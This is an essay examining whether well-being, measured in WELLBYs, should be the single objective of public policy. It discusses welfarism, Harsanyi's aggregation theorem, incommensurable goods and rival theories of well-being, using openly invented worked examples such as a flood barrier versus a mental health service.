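# Well-being as the single objective of policy, and the case for judgement over incommensurable goals

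## What would it take for well-being to be the single objective of policy?

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some economists and philosophers hold that governments should choose the policies that produce the most well-being. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham and the eighteenth-century utilitarians, and it has gained a new following as large surveys have begun to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. In *Why wellbeing should be the goal of policy*, the economist Layard (2022) argues that governments with a fixed budget should fund whatever increases well-being most per pound. Some opponents doubt that anyone can define or measure well-being precisely enough for this. Others object that policy serves several goals, such as health, liberty and fairness, with no common scale, so choosing among them takes judgement.

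### A choice between two projects

Suppose a regional authority has £10 million, enough to pay for a mental health service or a flood barrier but not both. The figures here are invented and much simplified. The service would treat 5,000 people and raise their life satisfaction by 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale for two years. The barrier would spare 4,800 residents a flood that would lower their satisfaction by 0.5 points for one year. It would also save ten people from drowning, who would each live another thirty years at a satisfaction of 7.

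Economists who want to compare such projects use the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. In the worked example in HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a programme raises a participant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, or 0.4 WELLBYs. By the same arithmetic, the mental health service yields 4,000 WELLBYs, and the barrier yields 2,400 for the residents who stay dry.

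The ten lives are harder to value, because their value depends on where on the scale a life stops being worth living. Frijters and Krekel (2022) put the score at which people are indifferent between living and not living at around 2, and note that the Treasury uses 1. This choice alone changes which project ranks higher, even though the effects of both projects stay the same. Counting from 1, the 300 extra years of life add 1,800 WELLBYs, and the barrier wins by 4,200 to 4,000. Counting from 2, they add 1,500, and the service wins by 4,000 to 3,900.

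### What the calculation requires

The total of WELLBYs is the maximand here, the quantity the authority wants to make as large as possible. Before it can maximise that total, the authority needs a definition of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers usually sort the definitions into three families: well-being is pleasure, or the satisfaction of desires, or having certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them. These definitions can lead to different assessments of the same patient. If treatment lifts his mood but everything he most wanted stays out of reach, he has gained a good deal on the pleasure theory and perhaps very little on the desire theory.

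Once it has defined well-being, the authority still needs a way to measure it. The usual measure is life satisfaction, people's own rating, from 0 to 10, of how satisfied they are with their life. Estimates of the harm done by floods vary widely with the measure chosen. The Treasury describes research for Anglian Water, a water company, that matched survey answers to records of actual incidents. Life satisfaction was about 0.51 points lower after sewage had flooded the inside of a home and 0.04 points lower after it had flooded only the outside. Converting the loss from indoor sewage flooding into money with the WELLBY gave £145,220 per property. A stated-preference survey, which asks people what they would pay to reduce the risk of a hypothetical flood, gave £101,500. The Environment Agency considers only the mental health costs of flooding, including treatment and lost earnings, and estimates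 them at £1,878 to £4,136 per adult per flood. These figures measure slightly different things, so an authority has to know which one it wants to measure.

It must also make sense to add well-being scores together. An ordinal scale only ranks options, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 would mean the same as scores of 1, 2 and 50. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences are meaningful too, just as the step from 10 to 20 degrees of temperature equals the step from 20 to 30. Adding up WELLBYs requires a cardinal scale because a rise from 3 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 7 to 8.

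Even a cardinal scale for each person is not enough, because the authority adds scores across people. Suppose a policy raises Ann's score by 2 and lowers Ben's by 3, so the total falls by 1. If nothing ties Ann's scale to Ben's, an analyst may multiply all of Ann's scores by ten without losing any information about Ann, and the total then rises by 17. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparisons of well-being between persons are meaningless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. He also proved that without them, and with only ordinal information, no satisfactory rule can turn individual well-being into a social ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, add Amartya Sen's later result that cardinal scales do not remove the impossibility if comparisons between persons are still ruled out. Anyone who maximises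 total well-being therefore has to assume that a point for Ann equals a point for Ben, and the Treasury lists this among the assumptions that studies of well-being typically make. Comparing one person's scores over time raises a related problem. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, distinguish a change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale that represents it. A patient who moves from 5 to 6 may be better off, or may only be using the numbers differently.

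The next requirement is a rule for combining the scores, which economists call a social welfare function. It turns everyone's levels of well-being into one ranking of outcomes. If two people score 8 and 2 in one outcome and 5 and 5 in another, a rule that adds the scores ranks the outcomes as equally good, at 10 each, while a rule that counts only the worst-off person's score ranks the second higher. Simple addition means, as What Works Wellbeing (2020) put it, that every individual counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable. Prioritarians reject the claim about points, because they think a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. They would want to know how low the patients' scores were before treatment.

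The rule has to weigh well-being across years as well as across people. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, discount future well-being slightly because the future is uncertain, and cite the official British rate of 1.5% a year. At that rate, a WELLBY twenty years away counts for about 0.74 of one today. If the flood in the example comes in the twentieth year, the barrier ranks below the service wherever the zero point lies.

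Last, only well-being may affect the ranking. Suppose the barrier required the authority to evict a family, or the service went only to people who had voted for the governing party. Under the single-objective rule, these facts matter only to the extent that they change somebody's well-being.

### Two older yardsticks

Governments used numerical measures to compare policies long before the WELLBY. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life from 0 to 1 by the quality of health in it. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Like the WELLBY, the QALY combines length and quality of life in one figure, but it measures only the quality of health, so a ruined house affects the total only through the illness it causes.

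Cost-benefit analysis can compare a wider range of policies because it values their gains and losses in money. The Treasury's guidance includes a hypothetical flood scheme that would cost £9 million and bring benefits worth £56 million to £62 million. A second design gives the same protection and adds paths for walking and cycling, at a total cost of £10.2 million. In the example, nobody can put a money value on what the paths do for well-being, so someone has to judge whether they are worth the extra £1.2 million. Money is also an imperfect measure of well-being because £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and an unweighted sum of pounds doesn't reflect this difference.

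British officials have linked all three units. The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* sets the bottom of the range to match the official value of a QALY as closely as possible, and takes the top from evidence on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The monetary value of a WELLBY therefore depends partly on the measures its supporters hope to improve on.

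### Welfarism

The requirement that only individual well-being count in social evaluation is called welfarism. Blackorby and Bossert state it exactly. Whether one option is better than another depends only on each person's well-being under the two options. Utilitarians compare options by adding up everyone's well-being, but giving absolute priority to the worst off is just as welfarist. Under welfarism, liberty and autonomy have only instrumental value, through their effects on people's lives.

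The main support for the view is Pareto indifference, the principle that two options are equally good if everyone is equally well off under both. Blackorby and Bossert draw on an argument by the political theorist Robert Goodin that one option can be better for society only if it is better for at least one member. Without this requirement, governments might impose changes as a gesture that benefit nobody and perhaps harm some people.

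Pareto indifference is a stronger condition than it may seem. Suppose a method can rank the options whatever people's levels of well-being are, and its ranking of any two options doesn't depend on well-being under a third. If there are at least three options, such a method satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if it is welfarist. A critic of welfarism who accepts the other two conditions must therefore accept that one option can be better than another even though it is better for no one.

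Some critics think a policy can wrong people without lowering their well-being. Two ways of acquiring land for the barrier might leave everyone equally well off, even though in one of them the authority denies the landowners a hearing. It seems reasonable to think that the authority wrongs them, whatever their later scores. Welfarists can answer that being denied a hearing makes a person's life worse, and that a good definition of well-being would count this. Blackorby and Bossert urge a comprehensive notion of well-being for this kind of reason. The answer works for many cases, but the more a definition includes, the less likely it is that a number from 0 to 10 captures it.

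Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, distinguishes ethical welfarism, which concerns well-being in whatever sense philosophical argument can justify, from technical welfarism, which concerns the quantity that analysts record. If the two differ, a policy can raise recorded well-being while lowering well-being in the ethically justified sense. A defender of the single objective needs a definition broad enough to make welfarism plausible and narrow enough for a survey to measure validly, and it is not obvious that one definition can be both.

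### One goal, one measure, one ranking

Layard and De Neve (2023) write in *The Case for Wellbeing* that "coherent choice is only possible if you have a single objective," and they ask for a common currency in which to rank all policies. Their position combines the claims that policy has one goal, that there is one measure of it, and that there is one complete ranking of the options. These claims are worth assessing separately because evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

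A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. If a barrier yields 4,200 WELLBYs, a service 4,000 and a library 3,100, the barrier ranks above the service and the service above the library, so the barrier ranks above the library. A ranking is a complete ordering if it is transitive and, for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. Ranking options by their total WELLBYs always gives a complete ordering, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

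Many other formulas also produce a complete ranking of policies. Suppose a government scores policies on health and on liberty and counts each point of liberty twice. A policy with 6 for health and 3 for liberty gets 12, and one with 8 and 1 gets 10. The government can score every other policy the same way, so it has a complete ranking with two goals. Layard and De Neve anticipate this argument and reply that only a single objective can determine the weights. But a legislature that sets the weight of liberty at two, and keeps to it, never contradicts itself. Their reply is better read as a demand for reasons why the weight should be two rather than three. That demand is fair, but it concerns whether the weights are justified, not whether the choice is coherent.

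There are other ways to accept one of these claims without another. A government might care only about well-being but think that it consists of pleasure and achievement, with no rate of exchange between them. It would then have a single goal but be unable to rank every pair of policies. Officials might also measure effects in a common unit without basing their decision on the total alone. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraisal, tells officials to express costs and benefits in pounds where they can, but it defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also covers effects with no money value, risks, and who gains and who loses. By contrast, *Value for money*, by Frayman, Krekel and colleagues, calls the ratio of benefit to cost "the key single number" for government spending.

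A decision also may not need a full ranking of the options. If the barrier is better than every other option, the authority can build it without knowing how the service compares with the library.

### Four ways to fail

When a committee cannot say which of two projects produces more good, the problem may have any of four causes, and each needs a different response.

The concept of well-being may be vague. Competent speakers who know all the facts can hesitate over whether a man is doing well if he is content only because he does not know that his friends despise him, just as they can hesitate over whether a man with thinning hair is bald. More data will not help them. The committee can repeat the calculation under each reasonable way of making the definition precise. If the barrier comes out best every time, the vagueness does not affect the decision. Otherwise, somebody has to choose a definition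 and be open about having chosen it.

When a measure is poor, a true value exists but is measured inaccurately. If the estimated treatment effect of 0.4 points could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the service yields between 2,000 and 6,000 WELLBYs, and we can't yet say how it compares with the barrier. The remedy is research with larger trials, longer follow-up and better questions.

Research does much less to resolve disagreement among citizens. People who share a definition and trust the survey may still differ over how much priority the worst off should have. Layard and De Neve concede that the choice of a social welfare function, including their own, "is not a scientific matter", and they expect views on it to differ however far the science advances. A poll can show how opinion divides, but reaching a decision takes a procedure that the losing side can accept, such as a vote, a negotiation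 or a public deliberation.

Finally, the goods may be incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes this from vagueness, where it is neither true nor false that the barrier is better than the service. If the two are incommensurable, it is false that the barrier is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equal. On that view, another survey cannot show the committee which project is better, because neither is, and a vote would only select one. The committee needs an account of how to choose well when no option is best. Philosophers add that comparisons hold only in some respect. The barrier and the service can have an exact ranking in WELLBYs and no ranking in overall merit, so a precise total does not by itself show that the goods behind it are commensurable.

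## What is the case for a single objective?

The idea that well-being should be the single objective is a little older than Bentham. Francis Hutcheson, a Scottish philosopher of the early eighteenth century, taught that the moral act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, and Bentham made this a test for laws and governments. He told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person and take the balance. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never explained why adding was the right way to combine these effects.

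Nineteenth-century economists mostly accepted happiness as the test of economic arrangements, and thought that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody can compare one person's happiness with another's, and that even for one person we can only rank situations, without saying how much better one is than another. If he was right, economists cannot say whether it is better for two people to have $50,000 each or for one to have $20,000 and the other $80,000. They can only approve changes that harm nobody, and few policies meet that test. To address this problem, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks soon proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Layard and De Neve complain that this gave economists an excuse to judge countries by national income, which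 counts a rich person's dollar the same as a poor person's.

Surveys revived the older idea. In 1974 Richard Easterlin used them to show that well-being in the United States had not risen since the Second World War, despite enormous economic growth. From the 1980s the psychologist Edward Diener and others worked out how to measure well-being and what explains it. In *A happy choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2020) present well-being as a goal that Enlightenment thinkers already acknowledged and that governments can now put into practice. They rely on people's own evaluations of their lives because they want a measure that respects citizens' political agency.

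### The formulas

Layard and De Neve start from two principles. Everybody's well-being is equally important, and social welfare rises if one person's well-being rises and nobody else's falls. Bentham's rule satisfies both. If Wᵢ is the well-being of person i, and Σᵢ means the sum over everyone, social welfare is

S = Σᵢ Wᵢ

Most policies have effects over several years, so the next formula adds up well-being in every year t and discounts it:

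S* = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ Wᵢₜ

Here δ is the discount rate, which they set at 1.5% a year to allow for uncertainty. Economists who work with incomes usually discount them by at least 3.5% a year, because they expect future people to be richer and to gain less from each extra pound. The difference is large for long-term problems such as climate change, since a benefit fifty years away keeps 47% of its weight at 1.5% but only 17% at 3.5%.

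The total would also rise if governments persuaded people to have more children, even if the average person's life became worse. Layard and De Neve avoid this result by counting WELLBYs per person born and ignoring a policy's effect on the number of births.

Prioritarians replace each person's well-being with a function of it:

S = Σᵢ f(Wᵢ)

The function f rises with well-being, but more and more slowly. In the earlier example of two people who score either 8 and 2 or 5 each, the plain sums tied. If f is the square root, the first outcome gets 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24 and the second gets 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47, so the equal outcome is better. Layard and De Neve mention a family of such functions, Wᵢ^λ/λ, where λ is at most 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain sum, and λ = 0.5 ranks outcomes as the square root does. As λ falls further, the rule approaches the view they associate with the philosopher John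 Rawls, that only the worst-off person's well-being counts.

They suggest choosing between these rules by imagining that you do not know which person you will be. They argue that most people dislike risk and would rather have a certain 5 than an even chance of 8 or 2. This thought experiment has not produced agreement, since Harsanyi used it to defend the sum and Rawls used it to defend giving priority to the worst off. In practice, they advise calculating the plain sum first and then checking how much the result changes under different versions of f.

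That is sensible, but the square root depends on where the scale begins. Suppose the second outcome gives both people 4.4 instead of 5. Counting from 0, the unequal outcome scores higher, by 4.24 to 4.20. Counting from 1, the Treasury's zero point, the equal outcome scores higher, by 3.69 to 3.65. A prioritarian who uses the square root therefore needs to know the zero point for every policy, whereas with the plain sum it matters only when a policy affects how long people live or how many people there are.

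### Coherence

Layard and De Neve think that coherence requires a single objective because several goals may point in different directions. The danger is real. Suppose a ministry cares about health, liberty and fairness, and prefers whichever of two policies does better on most of them. It has three policies to choose from, with these scores:

| Policy | Health | Liberty | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
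| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on liberty and fairness, C beats B on health and fairness, and A beats C on health and liberty. Whichever policy the ministry adopts, it prefers another, so it could keep paying to replace one with the next forever. Ranking policies by WELLBYs would avoid this cycle, but so would giving each goal a fixed weight. The example is therefore a reason to be consistent, but it doesn't settle how many goals to have.

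The ministry still needs a reason for its weights. Layard offers one in his chapter of the London School of Economics collection *Wellbeing* (Besley and Bucelli, 2022). He asks why various things are good. Health is good because people feel lousy without it, and he thinks wealth and freedom are good for similar reasons. But when he asks why it matters how people feel, he finds no further reason, because it self-evidently matters. He concludes that happiness is the most obvious candidate for the overarching good, and that we should weight everything else by how much it contributes to happiness.

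These questions suggest that feelings matter for their own sake, but they don't show that nothing else does. Someone can agree that illness is bad because of how it feels and still think it is bad in itself to be deceived or to live under a government nobody chose. If we ask her why, she may have no further answer, just as with feelings. Aristotle, whom Layard and De Neve credit with the idea of an ultimate end, thought this end included virtue and reason, so someone can believe in one ultimate end without thinking it is a feeling.

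### The price in every choice

When a policy-maker chooses between two policies that serve different objectives, she implicitly weights one objective against the other. Layard argues in Besley and Bucelli that it would be much better to do this openly, with a single criterion. In an invented example, a council without such a criterion introduces a speed limit that saves two lives a year and delays drivers by 400,000 hours, or 200,000 hours per life. It also refuses to build three pedestrian crossings, each of which would save one life a year and delay drivers by 50,000 hours. Building the crossings instead of introducing the speed limit would have saved three lives rather than two and delayed drivers by 150,000 hours rather than 400,000.

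The council has chosen a dominated option, meaning that some alternative is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. If it had valued a life at 100,000 hours and applied that value consistently, it would have built the crossings and rejected the speed limit. This is a powerful argument, and it doesn't depend on any theory of well-being, because anyone who cares about both lives and time should want to avoid the council's mistake.

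But a council that kept to a rate of 80,000 hours per life would avoid the mistake too, and so would one that kept to 150,000. The argument is a reason to settle on a rate, but it doesn't show whether any rate is correct. Nor can we infer the council's rate from a single decision. Adopting the speed limit shows that the council will give up 200,000 hours to save a life, but it might have been willing to give up a million. And a sensible rate can vary with circumstances. Citizens may want to give up more to protect a child walking to school than a climber who has chosen to take a risk.

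Supporters of the single objective would derive the price from well-being data, and it can differ greatly from the one officials use now. Layard puts the value of an extra year of life at up to £750,000 on the well-being approach. Existing methods, which rely on the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs or on what they say they would pay for safety, give less than £100,000. He says the higher value would justify a lockdown to save lives from COVID-19 and the lower ones would not. In the same collection, Paul Dolan, who also wants governments to use WELLBYs, emphasises harms of lockdowns that a focus on deaths had obscured. Johanna Thoma objects that anyone who uses a single metric has to settle contested moral questions first. Even so, an explicit price at least lets the public see what they disagree about.

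### What a pound buys

If the last pound spent on therapy produces more well-being than the last pound spent on roads, the government can raise total well-being by moving money from roads to therapy. It can keep doing this until the last pound produces the same amount in both. This is the reasoning behind Layard's rule that officials should fund whatever produces the most well-being per pound. He applies a similar test to redistribution, which he says should continue until any more would reduce total well-being.

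Layard's chapter in Besley and Bucelli gives rough estimates of what it costs the government to reduce the number of people in misery by one for a year. It costs about £180,000 by raising people above the poverty line, £100,000 through care for physical illness, £30,000 through programmes that help unemployed people into work, and £10,000 through treatment for depression and anxiety. If these figures are right, the money that lifts one person out of misery through higher income could do the same for eighteen people through treatment for depression and anxiety. Layard calls the analysis very crude. The figures are also averages, and the next patients may be harder to reach or treat than earlier ones, so a minister cannot work out from them exactly what another million pounds would achieve.

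The best-known evidence of waste measures benefits in years of life instead of well-being. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of ways to prevent premature death in the United States. It calculated each intervention's net cost per year of life saved, revising the published estimates where possible to use the same definitions. Of the 587 interventions, some saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control. At these medians, the money needed to save one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine.

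Tammy Tengs and John Graham, a policy analyst who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, then estimated what a better allocation could achieve. Using 185 of the interventions, they concluded that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year with the same money, or save as many lives as before and spend $31.1 billion less. Heinzerling (2002) describes and criticises this calculation in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*.

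Heinzerling, a law professor, found that 90 of the 185 interventions were environmental controls on toxins, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79 of these. Tengs and Graham nevertheless treated at least 59 of the 79 as partly or fully in force. Cancelling a control that was never in force frees no money for other uses, such as hospitals. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs stands by the conclusion that reallocation could save more lives for the same money. She had told the Senate that, according to the experts she and Graham interviewed, some controls might be in use even where no rule required them. Heinzerling thinks it unlikely that firms would volunteer for such expensive measures.

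The figure of 60,200 lives is therefore unreliable. Some of the enormous range in the 1995 study is also not evidence of poor decisions, because agencies had often rejected the most expensive controls for costing too much. The gap between medicine and injury prevention does not depend on those controls, but it is much smaller than the full range.

Another problem with calling the expensive programmes wasteful is that environmental rules usually protect ecosystems as well as people. As Heinzerling argues in her *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), an analyst who counts only human lives or years of life will therefore miss much of what the rules are for. If two programmes exist only to save lives, and one saves far fewer per dollar, it is wasteful to keep funding it at the other's expense. If they also serve other purposes, we need a common measure of all their purposes before we can call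 that wasteful. The argument from waste is therefore very strong within a single good, but across different goods it presupposes the common scale that opponents of the single objective deny exists.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi supplied what Bentham had left out, an argument for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think that no other advance in twentieth-century ethics may have mattered as much. It concerns prospects, which are options that may lead to different outcomes with certain probabilities. In their version, the theorem has these premises:

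1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto principle for prospects.)

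A ranking of prospects satisfies expected utility theory if it meets four conditions. It must be complete and transitive, which makes it a complete ordering. It must also be independent, which means that replacing both prospects with a third, with the same probability, does not change which is better. And it must be continuous, which means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. We can then assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

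The proof for two people, Ann and Ben, goes roughly as follows. Set the utility of each person's worst outcome at 0 and of the best at 1. An outcome then has a utility of 0.7 for Ann if it is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst. In the same way, set overall utility, V, at 0 when both have their worst outcome and at 1 when both have their best. Now take a policy that gives Ann a utility of a and Ben a utility of b, and compare two coin tosses:

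- If the first coin lands heads, Ann gets a and Ben gets b. If it lands tails, both get 0.
- If the second coin lands heads, Ann gets a and Ben gets 0. If it lands tails, Ann gets 0 and Ben gets b.

Ann has an even chance of a on either toss, and Ben has an even chance of b. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Their expected overall utilities must therefore be equal:

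½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Since V(0, 0) is 0, it follows that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). As long as Ben stays at 0, only Ann's interests can affect the overall ranking, so V(a, 0) is just a multiplied by some weight. The same is true of Ben, which gives

V(a, b) = (Ann's weight × a) + (Ben's weight × b)

Overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If we also assume that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, we can measure everyone's utility on the same scale and weight it equally.

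Egalitarians can object to the comparison of the coin tosses. If a and b are equal, the first toss always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, while the second always leaves one much worse off than the other. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake may prefer the first, and Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi adds up utilities, which may not be proportional to well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, adding utilities gives the prioritarian ranking, which puts well-being levels of 5 and 5 above 8 and 2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that Harsanyi's theorem establishes a link between risk and inequality. If, at every level of well-being, a gamble is exactly as good for a person as getting its average for certain, outcomes are ranked by the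 sum of well-being. If the certain average is always better, the worse off get priority.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to any one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to choose a scale on which well-being and utility coincide. This may justify adding up well-being on that scale, but it does not help an official who adds up survey answers, unless those answers follow the same scale.

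### Harsanyi without completeness

Harsanyi assumes that each person's ranking and the overall ranking are complete. Someone who thinks that a flood barrier and a mental health service are incommensurable rejects this assumption, so the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind. It shows what a complete ranking must look like if the other conditions hold, but it cannot prove that one exists.

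Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption. They represent a ranking by a set of utility functions instead of just one, and treat one prospect as at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. Given the Pareto principle and a technical condition, they prove that each of society's utility functions is still a weighted sum of individual utilities, but society may have many such functions, with different weights.

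Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility by 2 and lowers Ben's by 3, and society accepts any weight for Ann between one and two times Ben's. With equal weights the total falls by 1, and with a double weight for Ann it rises by 1, so the policy and doing nothing are incommensurable. Society's ranking can be incomplete in this way even if every individual's ranking is complete. If the policy raised Ann's utility by 4 instead, it would be better on every accepted weighting. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a more general result that assumes neither completeness nor continuity. For a finite population that satisfies all their Pareto conditions, overall value is still a sum, but it is a sum of vectors, and some totals can't be ranked against each other.

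A government could close the gaps in its ranking by choosing one set of weights and ignoring the rest. The ordinary Pareto principle allows this, and Danan and colleagues note that society's ranking can be complete even when nobody's own ranking is. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose another principle that limits the government's freedom. If no individual considers one prospect at least as good as another, society must not either. So if nobody can compare two prospects, society must leave them unranked. Without completeness, the case for adding up well-being holds up fairly well, but the case for a single total that ranks every policy does not.

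### Does anything else matter?

Some critics accept that well-being can be added up but deny that it is all that matters. Layard and De Neve discuss one of their examples, in which a train will kill five people unless you push a fat man off a bridge to his death. Counting the lives favours pushing him. Layard and De Neve reply that millions of people would feel worse about their own lives if society accepted such acts, so concern for well-being supports a rule against them. They defend legal rights in the same way, as laws that legislators make to promote social welfare. The only natural right they recognise is that each person's feelings count equally.

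This is a good defence of rights in public policy, since governments usually act in the open and people adjust to the rules. It works less well for a single killing that nobody would ever discover, because such a killing would not frighten anyone. The critics think the man has a claim not to be killed that doesn't depend on how other people would feel if they found out.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would connect ourselves to a machine that could make us feel anything we wanted. Many people say no, because they want their experiences to be real. Layard and De Neve ask instead whether someone having a lovely time in the machine would leave it for solitary confinement in a rat-infested cell. Most people would probably stay, but this shows only that they would give up reality to avoid terrible misery. Nozick's supporters can agree, because they need only claim that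 reality matters, not that it matters most. A fairer test would compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. Anyone who prefers the real one cares about something besides feelings. A defender of the single objective could count contact with reality as part of well-being, but a survey would not detect it, because the person in the machine would report the same satisfaction.

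Other people value nature for its own sake. If a developer drains a remote wetland that nobody visits or will ever miss, no one's life satisfaction need change, but many would think something valuable had been lost. Layard and De Neve care a great deal about sustainability, and their low discount rate gives future generations more weight than economists usually do. But they would protect the wetland for the sake of people who benefit from it, and they do not answer this criticism. Counting the well-being of animals would give a reason to protect the wetland's birds, but not a rare plant.

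Layard and De Neve accept that every ethical theory has problems, and they challenge their critics to propose an operational alternative. The challenge is fair, because a finance ministry has to divide up its budget every year. A critic who only lists the values it has neglected leaves it to make trade-offs between them by accident, as the council did with its speed limit. But an operational criterion can still leave out things that matter. National income is operational, and Layard and De Neve reject it as a measure of progress partly because it omits every source of well-being that people cannot buy. An alternative also doesn't have to rank every option by one total. A ministry could, for example, treat certain rights as limits and then choose, from the policies that respect them, the one that produces the most WELLBYs.

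## Is there an agreed definition of well-being to use?

Philosophers do not agree on what well-being is and are unlikely to agree soon. Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, thinks the dispute is about how much well-being depends on a person's state of mind and how much on the world. If only the mind counts, it makes no difference whether a person's beliefs about their life are true, and if only the world counts, how their life feels to them is irrelevant. Anyone who counts both has to say how much each matters, and critics can dispute any answer.

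A government might not need to settle which theory of well-being is correct. The theories could rank most policies the same way, or there could be good reasons to adopt one definition for public purposes even if it is incomplete.

### Three theories

Hedonists think a person's well-being is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. They count the pleasure of reading a novel or helping a friend as well as the pleasure of eating a good meal. The theory suits a government that wants a single quantity to maximise, because there is only one kind of thing to add up.

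Hedonism's main difficulty is that lives can differ in ways that matter to the people living them but don't change how those people feel. Nozick's machine is the famous example. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, gives a more ordinary one, in which a man gives up a valued ambition to help his family. Even if his new life contains more joy and less stress, he still seems to have made a sacrifice, because he lost what he would have accomplished. A hedonist would have to say that he lost nothing. Hedonists can reply that people who value accomplishment for its own sake tend to be happier, which would explain why so many people believe it matters in itself even if it doesn't.

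Desire theorists think well-being consists in getting what you want, so they can easily explain what the man lost. But people want many things that have nothing to do with their own lives. Someone might want a distant star to have a certain chemical composition. If it does, Scanlon says, his life is no better, unless he is an astronomer who has devoted his career to a theory about it. People also want things that are bad for them, as a heroin addict wants his next dose.

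Many desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she fully understood what she wanted. This excludes many foolish desires, but a well-informed woman can still want a stranger to succeed, and the stranger's success does not improve her own life. Requiring desires to be informed also makes desire itself less important. If you would want to learn French once you knew how much you would enjoy speaking it, the enjoyment is the reason to learn, and the desire adds nothing. Scanlon says instead that success in your aims makes your life better if the aims are worthwhile. But somebody then has to judge which aims are worthwhile, which desire theorists hoped to avoid.

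Objective list theorists accept that judgement and draw up a list of what is good for people. *Well-Being and Pluralism* (Mitchell and Alexandrova, 2020) uses the example of Guy Fletcher's list, which consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. A common objection is that a person may not care about something on the list. A committed hermit may get nothing from friends who interrupt his solitude, and it is hard to see how they make his life better. For a government, deciding how much weight to give each item is at least as big a problem. Scanlon doubts that any general theory could determine how much enjoyment counts against success, because the answer depends on a person's goals and circumstances.

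### A park, a road and a tax cut

The theories can have conflicting implications for policy, as well as for thought experiments about imaginary machines. Hersch gives the example of national parks. If most people have no wish to spend time outdoors, parks may look like a waste of money on a desire theory but a good investment on an objective list theory. With some invented details, the example can distinguish all three theories.

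A regional government with 40,000 residents has £2 million to spend. It can keep a national park open, resurface a noisy road, or cut taxes by £50 a person. Most residents would rather have the £50, even when they know all the facts, but the money would soon stop making any difference to how they feel. The 3,000 people who live beside the road no longer think about the noise, but it wakes them at night and leaves them irritable, and a quieter surface would improve their mood a good deal. The park gives its few visitors moderate pleasure, and thousands of schoolchildren learn about nature from it.

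| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Road | Park | Tax cut |
| Desire theory | Tax cut | Road | Park |
| Objective list that gives knowledge a high weight | Park | Road | Tax cut |

Nobody here disagrees about the facts, so more research would not help. The road is not the worst option on any of the three theories, and a government that couldn't decide between them might reasonably choose it as a compromise. But the government could not claim to be maximising well-being, because on two of the theories another option produces more.

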